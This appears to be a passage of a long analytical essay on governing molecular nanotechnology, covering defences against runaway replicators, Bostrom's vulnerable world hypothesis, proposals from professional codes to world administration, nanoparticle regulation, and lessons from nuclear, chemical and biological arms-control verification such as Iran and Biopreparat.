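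These figures depend on the replicators being wasteful. If they gave off a thousandth as much heat, which Drexler considered possible in theory, they could complete the last doubling in about 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans. Freitas knew of no design that came close to this efficiency, and thought a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would probably be inefficient.

Defenders would have much less warning of what Freitas called gray dust, replicators that would float in the air, take carbon from carbon dioxide, run on sunlight and eventually blot out the sun. In his example, they block one per cent of the light after 1.85 days and all of it after two days. If one per cent is the least that instruments can detect, the defenders have about three and a half hours to respond.

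Freitas suggested that better dust monitors might detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of full cover. At the same rate of growth, this would extend the warning to only about fourteen hours. The population doubles so quickly that a millionfold increase in sensitivity would add only ten and a half hours.

The darkness would help the defenders somewhat, because the machines would grow much more slowly once they were competing for light. Freitas calculated that they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. He proposed catching them with non-replicating robots carrying very fine nets. A million launching sites, about one per town, would each send up 88 kilograms of these robots, and together they could sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. The plan looks feasible on his assumptions, but only if somebody has built the robots and put them in place beforehand.

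The hardest attack to stop would be one that used replicators designed to kill rather than to feed. They could multiply quietly and then all start destroying living tissue at once. To find them in time, Freitas considered inspecting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. This would take about 10^21 tiny machines, which would have a combined volume of 1,000 cubic metres and use ten gigawatts of power. That is surprisingly little hardware, but the inspections would be hard to accept because somebody's machines would be entering every cell of every person.

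Joy told Freitas in 2000 that a shield against gray goo seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. His worry was reasonable, because a shield has to be everywhere, act without waiting for orders and destroy whatever it identifies as a threat. An error, or an attacker who took control of it, could therefore do the damage it was meant to prevent. Freitas limited this risk by preferring defenders that cannot copy themselves. His argument against blocking research on defences supports developing and stockpiling these machines more than it supports releasing them. People could presumably use satellites to look for unusual heat without putting robots in anyone's cells.

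A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* argued that the first military products of the technology would be things like diamond fighter aircraft and nuclear weapons grown in vats. People would have to survive those before anyone could dust the biosphere. Freitas's calculations don't address this problem, so he could be right in every detail and there might still be no safe path.

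### Watching everyone

If neither locks nor shields were reliable, the leading force could still try to watch everyone. Drexler called such policing by anything like a modern government "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease", and he doubted that people would stay perfectly vigilant forever. Bostrom later argued that some technologies might require similar policing.

Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he meant a world in which:

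- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups before they act
- no reliable mechanism solves the most serious problems between states
- people have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves

He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He thought it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis was false, though he did not claim that it was true.

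Different black balls would need different remedies. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, police would have to catch people while they were still preparing. Bostrom imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" for this purpose. Everybody would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and software would flag suspicious activity for officers, who would review it and send help or police. He estimated that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than one per cent of world output.

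Such surveillance would do little about a technology that gives an advantage to the state that strikes first, and Bostrom named atomically precise manufacturing as a possible example. The remedy in this case is a power above the states. Under his hypothesis, one superpower could fill that role if it became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. This is close to Drexler's leading force, but without the promise to leave other governments alone.

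Bostrom gave no overall verdict, and said that surveillance might help despots and that a captured world government might never allow people to try anything better. Critics have sometimes overlooked these reservations. The forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* described his proposal as a one-size-fits-all antidote, but its author conceded in the comments that the wording was sloppy, because Bostrom had offered only one consideration among others. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) questioned whether technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too much on governance.

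In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that totalitarianism radicalises many of those who would want to destroy civilisation, so harsh policing could create the people it was meant to catch. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin, since his main illustration is a character in a Chinese novel who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father.

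Bostrom's own reasoning suggests that this effect may be fairly small. Nobody knows how many would-be destroyers it would take to cause a catastrophe, and the answer could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the number who exist is a change of only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it would prevent the catastrophe in few of the possible cases. Bostrom estimated that it would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. By the same logic, a police state that doubled the number of such people would add only a little to the risk, and might offset this by catching most of them.

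Drexler and Bostrom disagree less than their language suggests, because both considered this kind of policing very dangerous. But Drexler assumed that shields would eventually make it unnecessary, while Bostrom also considered technologies against which no adequate defence exists, or where defence is much harder than attack. With such technologies, the choice is between permanent surveillance and probable devastation, so policing might be worth the risk even if it is roughly as dangerous as the technology itself. Bostrom's automated monitoring also partly answers Drexler's doubt about vigilance, since it relies less on people staying alert.

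In practice, Drexler and Bostrom differ more over when to begin. Drexler would have used secrecy and limited assemblers to gain time to build the shields. Bostrom pointed out that a black ball might give only hours or days of warning, while a surveillance system takes years to build, so governments might have to build it in advance and leave most of it switched off. He acknowledged that even an idle system could make oppression more likely. A government that built one now against molecular manufacturing would be accepting that risk to guard against a machine that nobody yet knows how to make.

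## The case for broad governance, and what it did in practice

The surveillance Bostrom described would give one authority enormous power. Other writers wanted to divide control among professional bodies, regulators, companies, courts and international agencies. They disagreed about what should make people obey. Some relied mostly on conscience and reputation, while others wanted a world body that could call on armed force.

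### Forrest's timetable

Forrest tied the strictness of regulation to what engineers could already do. He assumed that the United States would develop sealed laboratories first and an active shield later, and he derived four phases from that sequence.

| Phase | What exists | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No assembler | Private bodies write safety standards, and Congress sets up an agency before the first assembler works |
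| 2 | An assembler, but no sealed laboratory | Inspectors watch the main developers closely, and guards protect assemblers from theft |
| 3 | Sealed laboratories, but no active shield | Anyone may experiment in a sealed laboratory, and guarded facilities make the approved products |
| 4 | An active shield | Most controls end, and consumers and perhaps courts take over much of the work |

Most of the rules belong to Phase 2. Forrest proposed stationing expert inspectors in the most important laboratories and having others visit the rest. To make corruption less likely, the inspectors would work in teams, earn good salaries and change posts regularly.

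He also wanted to sort products by what they contain. Existing agencies could review a pocket supercomputer, which contains no assembler. A machine that makes only food contains assemblers that cannot copy themselves, so a specialist agency would examine it. Anything with a self-copying assembler would probably have to wait for Phase 3.

In Phase 3 the owners of the guarded facilities could undercut almost every other manufacturer. Forrest wanted to treat these facilities as public utilities, so that citizens and companies would have fair access.

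Forrest considered relying only on voluntary standards. According to the legal scholar Michael Baram, whom he cites, these had worked where people understood the technology well and the threat of damages made companies careful. Nobody yet understood assemblers well enough. If assemblers destroyed the biosphere, no developer could pay the damages, and there might be no survivors to claim them. Forrest therefore wanted a government agency to enforce the standards.

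One of Forrest's sample standards would limit an assembler to twenty generations of copies. If the number doubled each generation, one escaped machine would become about a million. At the mass of Drexler's replicator, a million of them together would weigh about twenty billionths of a gram. Developers could meet this limit however they liked, but inspectors would have to test each design. A rule that prescribed a particular counter in the hardware would be easier to check, and Forrest would have moved to such rules once engineers knew which designs worked.

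The timetable is attractive because the strictest rules last only as long as the greatest danger. But it works only if the inventions arrive in the expected order and regulators notice them. If a secret laboratory built the first assembler, the world would be in Phase 2 while the regulators still thought it was in Phase 1. Forrest also didn't plan for the possibility that nobody could build a shield. In that case, the guards and utilities of Phase 3 would be permanent, and the arrangement would look much more like rule by a leading force.

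### The example of Asilomar

Reynolds thought biologists had already shown how to regulate a frightening technology. In the early 1970s they were learning to move genes between species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg began research with tumour viruses and *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Some colleagues feared the work might create an infectious cancer, and he agreed to wait.

More than a hundred scientists discussed such risks in 1973 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg and others then published a call for a moratorium on experiments that might produce deadly microbes. Scientists generally observed it until 1975, when participants at a second Asilomar meeting worked out detailed guidelines. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American medical research, based rules for its grant holders on these guidelines.

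The rules combined physical containment, which kept organisms inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which meant using organisms that could not survive outside it. NIH relaxed the rules as experience showed that the fears were exaggerated. Many companies followed the rules voluntarily, and standard licensing contracts came to require compliance.

Reynolds considered this the most successful control of any technology in the twentieth century. He credited "soft law", norms that people follow without legal compulsion. Colleagues notice misconduct that officials would miss, and people who feel morally bound will obey even where the law cannot reach them. Newcomers also learn this attitude from their colleagues.

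The example supports a weaker conclusion than Reynolds drew from it, because he says that the feared epidemics turned out not to be a real threat. The guidelines let a new industry grow and kept the public fairly calm, but they can hardly have prevented a disaster that was not going to happen. They were also not entirely soft, because a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grant.

They also did nothing about people who wanted dangerous organisms. As Hughes points out, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the 1972 treaty against such weapons, and later applied the new genetic methods to smallpox. The expansion came in the same decade as Berg's caution, which shows that an honest profession can police itself well while a government elsewhere does what the profession fears.

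### A professional code

The participants in the Monterey workshop consciously followed the Asilomar model when they drafted the Foresight Guidelines. The version that Reynolds quotes has six other development principles besides the rule against replicators that can copy themselves in the wild:

- Designers should avoid letting self-copying systems evolve.
- Copied instructions should contain no errors.
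- Designs should limit the spread of replicating systems and make them traceable.
- Developers should study the environmental effects of their work and try to limit them to the intended ones.
- The industry should regulate itself where possible, with cheaper insurance for companies that comply.
- Only responsible people who accept the Guidelines should get the means to develop the technology, though anyone may have products that satisfy them.

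According to *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), Bill Joy helped with the part about insurance by suggesting at the May 2000 discussion that developers should have to carry it. An insurer might well insist on good practice to avoid paying for ordinary accidents. But Forrest's point about damages applies to insurers too, since no company could cover the loss of the biosphere.

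The final principle is hard to reconcile with a voluntary code, because someone has to decide who is responsible and keep the technology from everyone else. That is much closer to control by a leading group. Jacobstein acknowledged how hard it would be to agree on who the "responsible members" of the international community are.

By 2006 Jacobstein had rewritten the Guidelines as three scorecards, on which professionals, companies and governments would rate themselves from 0 to 5. He called researchers' ethics an imperfect but important first line of defence, to be backed by technical safeguards, regulation, monitoring and perhaps an "immune system" of defensive machines. Later versions might become law, with surprise inspections and stiff penalties. He accepted that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls.

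He also said that existing arms treaties might not cover weapons made by molecular manufacturing. But he thought it could be wrong to bring the whole technology under those treaties, because it is more like chemistry than like chemical weapons.

The Guidelines were meant to win endorsement from research funders. Jacobstein reports that the Guidelines' open discussion of long-term risks and regulation made acceptance difficult. The Foresight Institute had to rely on persuasion, whereas NIH could make its post-Asilomar rules a condition of its grants.

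### Modest regulation

Reynolds wanted to add some law to the professional code while leaving civilian researchers free to work. He would regulate research to keep it safe, but not to prevent people from learning something. He thought the American constitution might forbid regulation for that second purpose. Laboratories would have to contain their replicators and make them depend on ingredients that do not occur in nature.

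He saw deliberate abuse as the real problem, however, and proposed several partial measures against it. Only licensed professionals would handle the riskiest devices, and export controls would slow their spread to hostile states. Designers could encrypt a replicator's instructions, so that a mutation would produce nonsense, and keep a record of any changes to its software. These measures would not stop everyone, and Reynolds noted that people already evade the rules on explosives through theft, bribery or mixing fertiliser with fuel oil.

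He says regulation should concentrate on abuse, but the method he admires most works best against carelessness. His best defence is probably that a committed profession would provide many witnesses, and a would-be attacker might need help from some of them. This makes sense while the work takes a large team, but much less sense once a single person can do it.

He also hoped the Guidelines would protect the field from Congress. He recalled a 1995 cover story in *Time* about internet pornography, based on research that critics later discredited. People generally believed the story had prompted the Communications Decency Act. A body of careful thought about nanotechnology might restrain legislators if a similar panic broke out.

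### A world administration

Phoenix doubted that one kind of institution could govern nanotechnology alone. He and Robert Chappell sketched an alternative in the Foresight Institute's *Administering Nanotechnology*. They drew on the writer Jane Jacobs, who had described the different moral codes of people who guard things and people who trade.

Guardians, such as soldiers and police officers, want safety and are ready to use force and secrecy. Commercial people want profit and depend on honest dealing. Phoenix and Chappell added "librarians", who want information to be free, such as the volunteers who write the Linux operating system and give it away.

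Their proposed body would have a branch for each group, and each branch would work out its own answer to a question before bargaining with the other two. Together they would inspect military programmes, certify developers and products, and settle disputes such as whether to release instructions for making mind-altering drugs. The major industrial nations would sit in the guardian branch, while the commercial branch might resemble a large consortium. The body would rely on a balance of power between branches instead of majority rule, although members could vote within a branch.

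Phoenix (2002), in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, preferred several organisations to one, because he thought even distinct branches would be hard to run within a single organisation. An organisation that mixes the codes can become what Jacobs called a "monstrous moral hybrid". Phoenix's example was the American companies that once hired violent men to break strikes. He also warned that if nobody had the job of using force against the worst abuses, somebody would eventually exploit a flaw.

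This is a good argument against letting the agency that polices nanofactories also sell them. It doesn't settle who wins when a guardian wants to suppress a design and a librarian wants to publish it. The three branches of the single body would at least have to negotiate, whereas among separate organisations the one with the weapons would probably win.

In October 2003 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology called for a collaborative international administration of molecular nanotechnology. KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) quotes the center's director, Treder, as saying this would be extremely difficult to design and even harder to put in place. It might take twenty years, and the technology could arrive in ten or fifteen, before the administration was ready.

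Hughes went further than any of them. He welcomed professional codes as a first step that could gain time, but thought only binding international rules would be enough. He proposed agencies that would investigate laboratories in every country, and treaties that would specify in advance what would trigger enforcement, which could range from economic sanctions to military force.

The agencies would watch for new diseases and for the heat of runaway replicators. They would monitor scientific publications for dangerous research, and authorities would review some papers before publication. Manufacturers would sell DNA-writing machines only to approved laboratories, as the biologist George Church suggested. A special tax on companies would fund research on defences, because private investors see little profit in preventing a hypothetical catastrophe.

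Hughes acknowledged the obstacles, noting that the United States and Russia had never accepted anytime, anywhere inspections of their nuclear facilities and that the United Nations could not even stop the killing in Darfur. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention but stayed in the treaty. Hughes mistakenly said it had withdrawn, though the rejection supports his point just as well.

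He conceded that his plan might sound as quixotic as a voluntary renunciation of the technology, but answered that there was no other choice. This hardly answers the objection, because he rejects a moratorium on the grounds that governments will not carry it out, yet his own regime requires the same governments to open their military laboratories. A better reply would be that his regime requires governments to give up less than a moratorium would, since they keep the medicines, the energy and the profits. This might persuade most countries, but a government that wants the weapons would still have to give them up.

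### Learning from experience or acting in advance

Reynolds and Hughes disagreed about when to regulate as well as how forcefully. Reynolds wanted regulators to move in small steps and learn from experience, while Hughes wanted the whole system in place before the threat appeared.

To argue for small steps, Reynolds cited what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls paradoxes of the regulatory state, in which rules defeat their own purpose. American law on workplace poisons was so strict that the responsible agency had managed to control only ten. Tough standards for new cars raise their prices, so people keep their dirty old ones longer. A company that must adopt the best available technology has little reason to invent something better, because it would then have to buy it.

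At least two of these could apply to molecular manufacturing. Officials might hesitate to enforce a rule that would shut down half of chemistry, and delay would keep older, more polluting factories in business. But Sunstein's examples involve harms that a government can observe and then correct. If a standard for cars works badly, officials can change it. Hughes has the better argument on this point, because small steps are much riskier if the first serious mistake might leave no chance to correct it.

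Marchant and Sylvester's *Transnational Models for Regulation of Nanotechnology* gives a reason to doubt that governments would act in advance. It found that pollution treaties usually cover a few substances that nearly everybody already considers harmful. The Stockholm Convention began with a "dirty dozen" that its members were ready to ban anyway. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer became feasible only after DuPont, the main manufacturer of the chemicals concerned, found alternatives and agreed to stop production. Governments had been discussing mercury for years without agreement when Marchant and Sylvester wrote in 2006, and did not adopt a treaty until 2013. Since governments took that long to act on a known poison, a treaty on machines that nobody has built seems a long way off.

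Marchant and Sylvester wrote mainly about environmental harm, but fear of weapons has sometimes led governments to act faster. For example, governments agreed on the Outer Space Treaty before any state had stationed weapons of mass destruction in orbit. However, the treaty's members gave up relatively little and did not have to open their laboratories.

### Lerner's objections

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, the law professor Craig Lerner (2018) doubts that scientists around the world would give up pioneering experiments to follow a voluntary code when success could bring them money and fame. He adds that the experiments might be cheap enough to hide. Yet later in the article he recommends voluntary guidelines for artificial intelligence, modeled on Asilomar, because scientists may accept them to avoid stricter laws. The two passages are compatible only if he expects such codes to restrain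 most scientists but not all.

Lerner was harsher about global institutions. He expected them to have trouble getting started, because countries stand to gain and lose different amounts from a technology. He also expected groupthink, because officials do better by agreeing with their superiors than by being right too early. He preferred many independent efforts. If ten teams each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. He thought the same people working as one group would do considerably worse.

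The calculation is correct, but it also counts against his argument. If ten countries each have a 10 per cent chance of letting a dangerous replicator escape, the chance that at least one does so is again 65 per cent. Independent efforts help when one success is enough, as in the search for a defence, but they add to the danger when one failure is enough to cause harm. This suggests leaving research on defences to competing teams while holding every laboratory to the same containment standards.

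Lerner also feared that a global authority might become tyrannical. Voters can remove a national government, but it is unclear who would vote under global governance, or how anyone would count the votes. Officials who believe they are saving humanity may be quick to override dissent, and new technology could make them more powerful. Hughes's proposal is open to this objection, since his agencies could censor research and call on troops. Hughes valued open societies, in which unions and campaigners can raise the alarm, and hoped that popular pressure would keep the agencies honest, but he described no procedure for dismissing the people in charge.

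A code is unlikely to oppress anyone, but a hostile government can ignore it. A world agency might restrain that government, but only if it had enough power to be dangerous itself. Forrest's national agency avoids the worst of both problems, but it has no authority abroad.

### From self-copying machines to small particles

Governments never had to choose among these plans for assemblers. They began by funding research on nanotechnology. The American act of 2003 did this without creating licences, inspectors or limits on what anyone could build. Congress also asked the National Research Council for a one-time study of responsible development, including self-replicating machines, their release into nature and possible defences, so it knew about the older fears.

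The act also supported research on health, the environment and public opinion. According to *Settling into the midstream?* (Bosso, 2016), federal spending on environmental, health and safety research in nanotechnology rose from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010. The 2010 figure was still only about 5 per cent of the $1.7 billion the government spent on nanotechnology research that year.

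Official attention had moved to particles. Bosso reviewed nearly ninety scholarly papers on governance published from 2003 to 2013. The earliest focus on a revolutionary technology and how to avoid a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food. Those from about 2006 focus on what particles might do in the body and whether existing laws could deal with them. The later ones discuss industry codes, certification and gradual adjustment.

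In *Innovative and Responsible Governance of Nanotechnology for Societal Development*, Roco, Harthorn and colleagues described the same change from inside the programme Roco had helped to found. They reported in 2010 that governance had focused on "passive nanostructures", such as particles and coatings, and that extreme predictions had receded.

Scientists' doubts about assemblers were part of the reason, but particles were also already on sale, and workers were breathing them. Bosso adds that treating nanotechnology as unique had helped to win research money but was of little use to regulators. They could treat a carbon nanotube like an asbestos fibre if it behaved like one, but if the risks were wholly new, they could only wait for evidence or forbid everything.

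The shift made sense for public health, but it pushed aside the original question. It also changed the public's role. The ETC Group had wanted citizens to decide whether a technology should go ahead, but the new programmes surveyed them, held discussions with them and put exhibits in museums. Bosso found that many of the early papers expressed the hope that educating people would lead them to accept the technology.

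### Asking companies to volunteer

Britain and the United States both began by asking companies to report what they were making. The British environment department opened a voluntary reporting scheme in September 2006, which received only about a dozen submissions in two years.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. By December, 29 companies and associations had sent information on 123 materials. Four had agreed to join a more demanding version that involved developing new data. The agency estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the market had gone unreported.

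Roco and colleagues judged that these schemes and a similar effort in California had "limited impact". Bosso considered the American scheme a failure that exposed the agency's weakness. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed companies to withhold much of what they knew as confidential business information, and it had let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without systematic testing. A company that didn't share its information therefore broke no rule and revealed nothing to its competitors.

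These companies did not want to hurt anyone, and officials asked them only for information. Similar requests seem unlikely to persuade a secret weapons laboratory to reveal itself. But the schemes' failure doesn't refute everything Reynolds said about norms. Asilomar began with scientists who were worried about their own experiments and whose main funder shared their concern, whereas the reporting schemes began with officials who wanted data from companies that saw little reason to provide it.

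France soon got far more reports than Britain by making reporting compulsory. In 2013 it began requiring companies to declare each year the nanomaterials they made, imported or distributed, and it received more than 3,000 declarations in the first year. The French and British counts are not strictly comparable, because one company may file many declarations and distributors had to report too, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain all of it.

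### The rules that bind

REACH, the main European law on chemicals, requires companies to register substances and supply safety data. Since January 2020 it has explicitly required separate information on nanoforms, the versions of a substance made of very small particles. A company that sells a registered substance as both a coarse powder and a nanoform must describe the nanoform and assess its risks.

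Cosmetics face stricter rules. Manufacturers must generally notify the European Commission before selling a product that contains nanomaterials, and the label must mark them with the word "nano". In 2024 the Commission banned several nanomaterials from cosmetics, including particles of gold, platinum and copper. Companies could not put new products containing them on the market from February 2025, and shops had to stop selling the remaining ones by November 2025.

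American law has also become firmer. Bosso expected no fundamental reform without a crisis, because the main environmental laws dated from the 1970s and the interested parties could not agree on changes. Reform came sooner than he expected. Congress overhauled the Toxic Substances Control Act, one of those 1970s laws, in June 2016, within weeks of the journal accepting his paper. In 2017 the EPA required a one-time report from companies that made or processed certain nanoscale materials.

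None of these rules was written for assemblers, and most would probably not cover them. The European definition of a nanomaterial covers materials made of solid particles, at least half of which measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. A nanofactory the size of a desktop appliance would fall outside this definition because it is not a particle. Even Drexler's free-living replicator might be too large, since a billion carbon atoms packed as tightly as diamond would make a cube about 180 nanometres on a side.

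Other laws might apply to such machines, including those on weapons, product safety and pollution. But regulators would have to extend these laws to cover a machine that copies itself, and the particle rules are little help with that.

### What particles can teach about assemblers

Nobody has broken the Foresight rule against replicators in the wild, because nobody has been able to build one. The lack of violations is therefore no evidence that scientists would obey the rule if they could break it. Forrest's phases are also untested, because the world has never left the first one.

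The ETC Group asked for a moratorium on new nanomaterials in 2002, and REACH's specific requirements for nanomaterials took effect in 2020. Detailed rules thus came about eighteen years after a prominent warning, even though they covered products already on sale in a single bloc that already had working institutions. By comparison, Treder's estimate of twenty years for a worldwide administration of something far more dangerous looks optimistic.

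They also count against relying on voluntary disclosure, and so favour the compulsory notice and inspectors that Forrest wanted over a purely professional code. This inference is fairly safe, because the incentives to hide an assembler would be much stronger than those to hide a sunscreen ingredient.

Governments might not always be slow. Particles frightened few people, and the evidence of harm emerged gradually. A working assembler would cause far more alarm. Within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, the United States passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put nuclear materials under strict federal control. Plans for international control went before the United Nations in 1946 but failed. If an assembler followed the same pattern, the country that built it might soon have something like Forrest's national agency, while diplomats were still arguing over Hughes's international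 one.

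## Can a ban be checked, and is a leaky ban worse than none?

Forrest and Drexler rejected a worldwide ban mainly because they thought nobody could verify it. Reynolds agreed, and divided the difficulty into four problems that he considered insuperable:

- Definition: nobody can say exactly which research the ban forbids.
- Concealment: laboratories can easily hide the work.
- Bureaucracy: officials would have to approve a great deal of legitimate research in advance.
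- Perfection: a ban that misses a few projects does as much harm as no ban, or more.

Whether a ban must be perfect matters most, because every ban leaks. If a leaky ban is still worth having, problems with definition, concealment or bureaucracy only make it less effective or more expensive. But if Reynolds was right that a ban must be perfect, any one of these problems could be reason enough to reject it.

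### Drawing the line

According to Reynolds, if building assemblers were banned, a huge amount of research that people could readily use to build one would still be legal, and only the final stages would move underground. A broader ban would cover everything from high-precision chip manufacturing to much of biotechnology. The loose use of the word "nanotechnology" made it even harder to define what a ban should cover.

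Arms treaties often get around this problem by banning a purpose instead of a technique. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to make toxic chemicals as weapons but lets them make the same chemicals for medicine, research or industry. The Biological Weapons Convention treats germs in a similar way. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. Governments have still limited missiles, aircraft and warships, all of which have civilian counterparts.

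But if a ban defines what it prohibits by purpose, inspectors have to work out what a laboratory intends. The peaceful-use version of Howard's draft treaty had the same weakness. These conventions also ban weapons but not the underlying science, so a ban on research into molecular manufacturing would go further than any of them. Hughes concluded from the conventions' history that completely prohibiting nuclear, chemical or biological technology had never been politically feasible, because people wanted the benefits.

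### What inspectors can look for

Reynolds compared the signs that might give secret work away. A nuclear programme needs large plants to enrich its fuel, a chemical weapons programme needs unusual ingredients, and a biological one may need odd organisms or nutrients. The main tools for research on molecular manufacturing in 2003 were computers and scanning microscopes, so a team could hide this research inside an ordinary electronics or biotechnology project.

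| Field | Possible signs | Inspection system | Best-known violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Enrichment plants, rare isotopes, stray uranium particles | Regular inspections of declared material | Iran's secret programme |
| Chemical | Ingredients, stockpiles, residues | Regular inspections, plus short-notice ones on request | Syria's continued use of chemical weapons |
| Biological | Unusual organisms and nutrients | None | The Soviet programme |
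| Molecular manufacturing, before the first assembler | Little beyond ordinary laboratory equipment | None | None, since no ban exists |

Reynolds was perhaps generous about biology, since a germ-weapons laboratory can use much the same fermenters and freezers as a vaccine plant. Research on molecular manufacturing seems most similar to biology, which has the weakest inspections.

He accepted that more obvious signs would appear once the research was advanced enough, but thought that a ban would have lost all credibility by then. He didn't explain why these signs could not appear before the first assembler worked. If the work needed the special facilities Gubrud expected, or the large staff Drexler expected, a programme would be big enough to notice for some time before it succeeded. A ban would then be hard to check at first, easier for a while, and very hard again once people had small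 nanofactories.

### What the treaties caught and missed

Nuclear inspectors have the most information to work with. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what governments tell it about their nuclear material. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), governments with comprehensive IAEA agreements must declare their entire inventory of certain materials and the facilities connected with them.

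In 2024 the IAEA applied these safeguards in 190 countries and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. It could conclude for only 75 of those countries that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could confirm the peaceful use of the material governments had declared, but could not rule out secret material. The number was still 75 for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

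A government that cheats can be caught, as Iran was. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Iran began investing secretly in its nuclear programme in the late 1990s and early 2000s. An opposition group exposed the work in 2002, and inspectors then went in and found that Iran had broken its obligations. Nuclear work also leaves traces that are hard to clean up. The head of the IAEA told its board in June 2025 that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites they had visited in 2019 and 2020.

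Inspectors can look for such traces only while the government lets them in. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let the IAEA into those sites since. Iran argued in February 2026 that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable", as the IAEA (2026) reported to its board. The United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly demanded access that November, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

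By then the agency had lost track of a stockpile of enriched uranium. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) puts it at about 440 kilograms, enriched to 60 per cent. That would contain roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms the agency treats as approximately enough for a bomb. The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, but two months later the uranium was still unaccounted for.

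In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom imagined that a laboratory had just built an assembler and that dangerous replicators would be much easier to make than defences. He thought countries would then have to limit the uses of assemblers and monitor one another thoroughly. If some refused to join and persuasion failed, a coalition would have to compel them, using no more force than necessary and perhaps compensating their people afterwards. The bombing of Iran suggests a difficulty with this plan, because an attack can wreck a facility and still leave the attackers knowing less than before about what their opponent has. A replicator would also be much easier to move than several hundred kilograms of uranium.

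Chemical inspectors have stronger powers on paper. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 193 members, makes routine visits to check compliance. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of another, which can start within 12 hours of notification, and the accused government has no right to refuse. In the treaty's first twenty-five years no member asked for one. By July 2023, however, the organisation's inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that governments had declared.

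It had less success with Syria, which joined in 2013. According to Wasil and colleagues, Syria went on using chemical weapons and did not cooperate with investigations. The organisation suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021, but Russia protected Syria with vetoes in the Security Council. Other governments knew about the violation and still could not agree on a response. Reynolds did not list this problem, though it could be as serious as concealment.

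The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors. In 1973 the Soviet Union, one of its members, began a secret programme called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992.

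Negotiators spent much of the 1990s trying to add inspections to the treaty. When the United States rejected their draft in 2001, its ambassador made much the same argument as Reynolds, that a government could still hide significant work in places it had no duty to declare. American officials also worried about protecting companies' secrets.

In both Iran and the Soviet Union, people exposed the secret before inspectors did. Somebody might also expose a project to build an assembler, and Joy wanted scientists to report such work. But nuclear inspectors could follow up the tip about Iran by looking for physical evidence, whereas an inspector who enters a room full of computers and microscopes may find nothing to contradict an innocent explanation. Biopreparat also kept its secret for sixteen years despite having tens of thousands of staff, and a team of fifty would have far fewer potential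 defectors.

Reynolds was therefore probably right that a government could hide early research. His case is weaker against a ban aimed at the large projects likely to succeed, because these have more staff and equipment to find.

### Permission in advance

Reynolds expected a ban to require official approval for any research close to what was banned, which would slow science and still miss secret laboratories. The IAEA's workload gives some idea of the burden. It makes 3,000 checks a year at 1,300 sites, or about 2.3 per site. If a ban on molecular manufacturing covered 100,000 laboratories, a figure invented for illustration, inspectors working at the same rate would have to make about 230,000 checks a year, or 77 times as many.

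However, paperwork can make cheating easier to recognise. Uranium particles at an undeclared site are suspicious because the government has a duty to declare its nuclear material. If every laboratory had to register its scanning microscopes, an inspector who found an unregistered one could report a violation without having to discover what it was for. Some of the bureaucracy Reynolds disliked would therefore reduce the concealment he thought made a ban hopeless. The reduction would be small, since scientists often build these microscopes themselves, and the burden of registration would fall almost entirely on people doing harmless work.

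### A ban that stops 99.999 per cent

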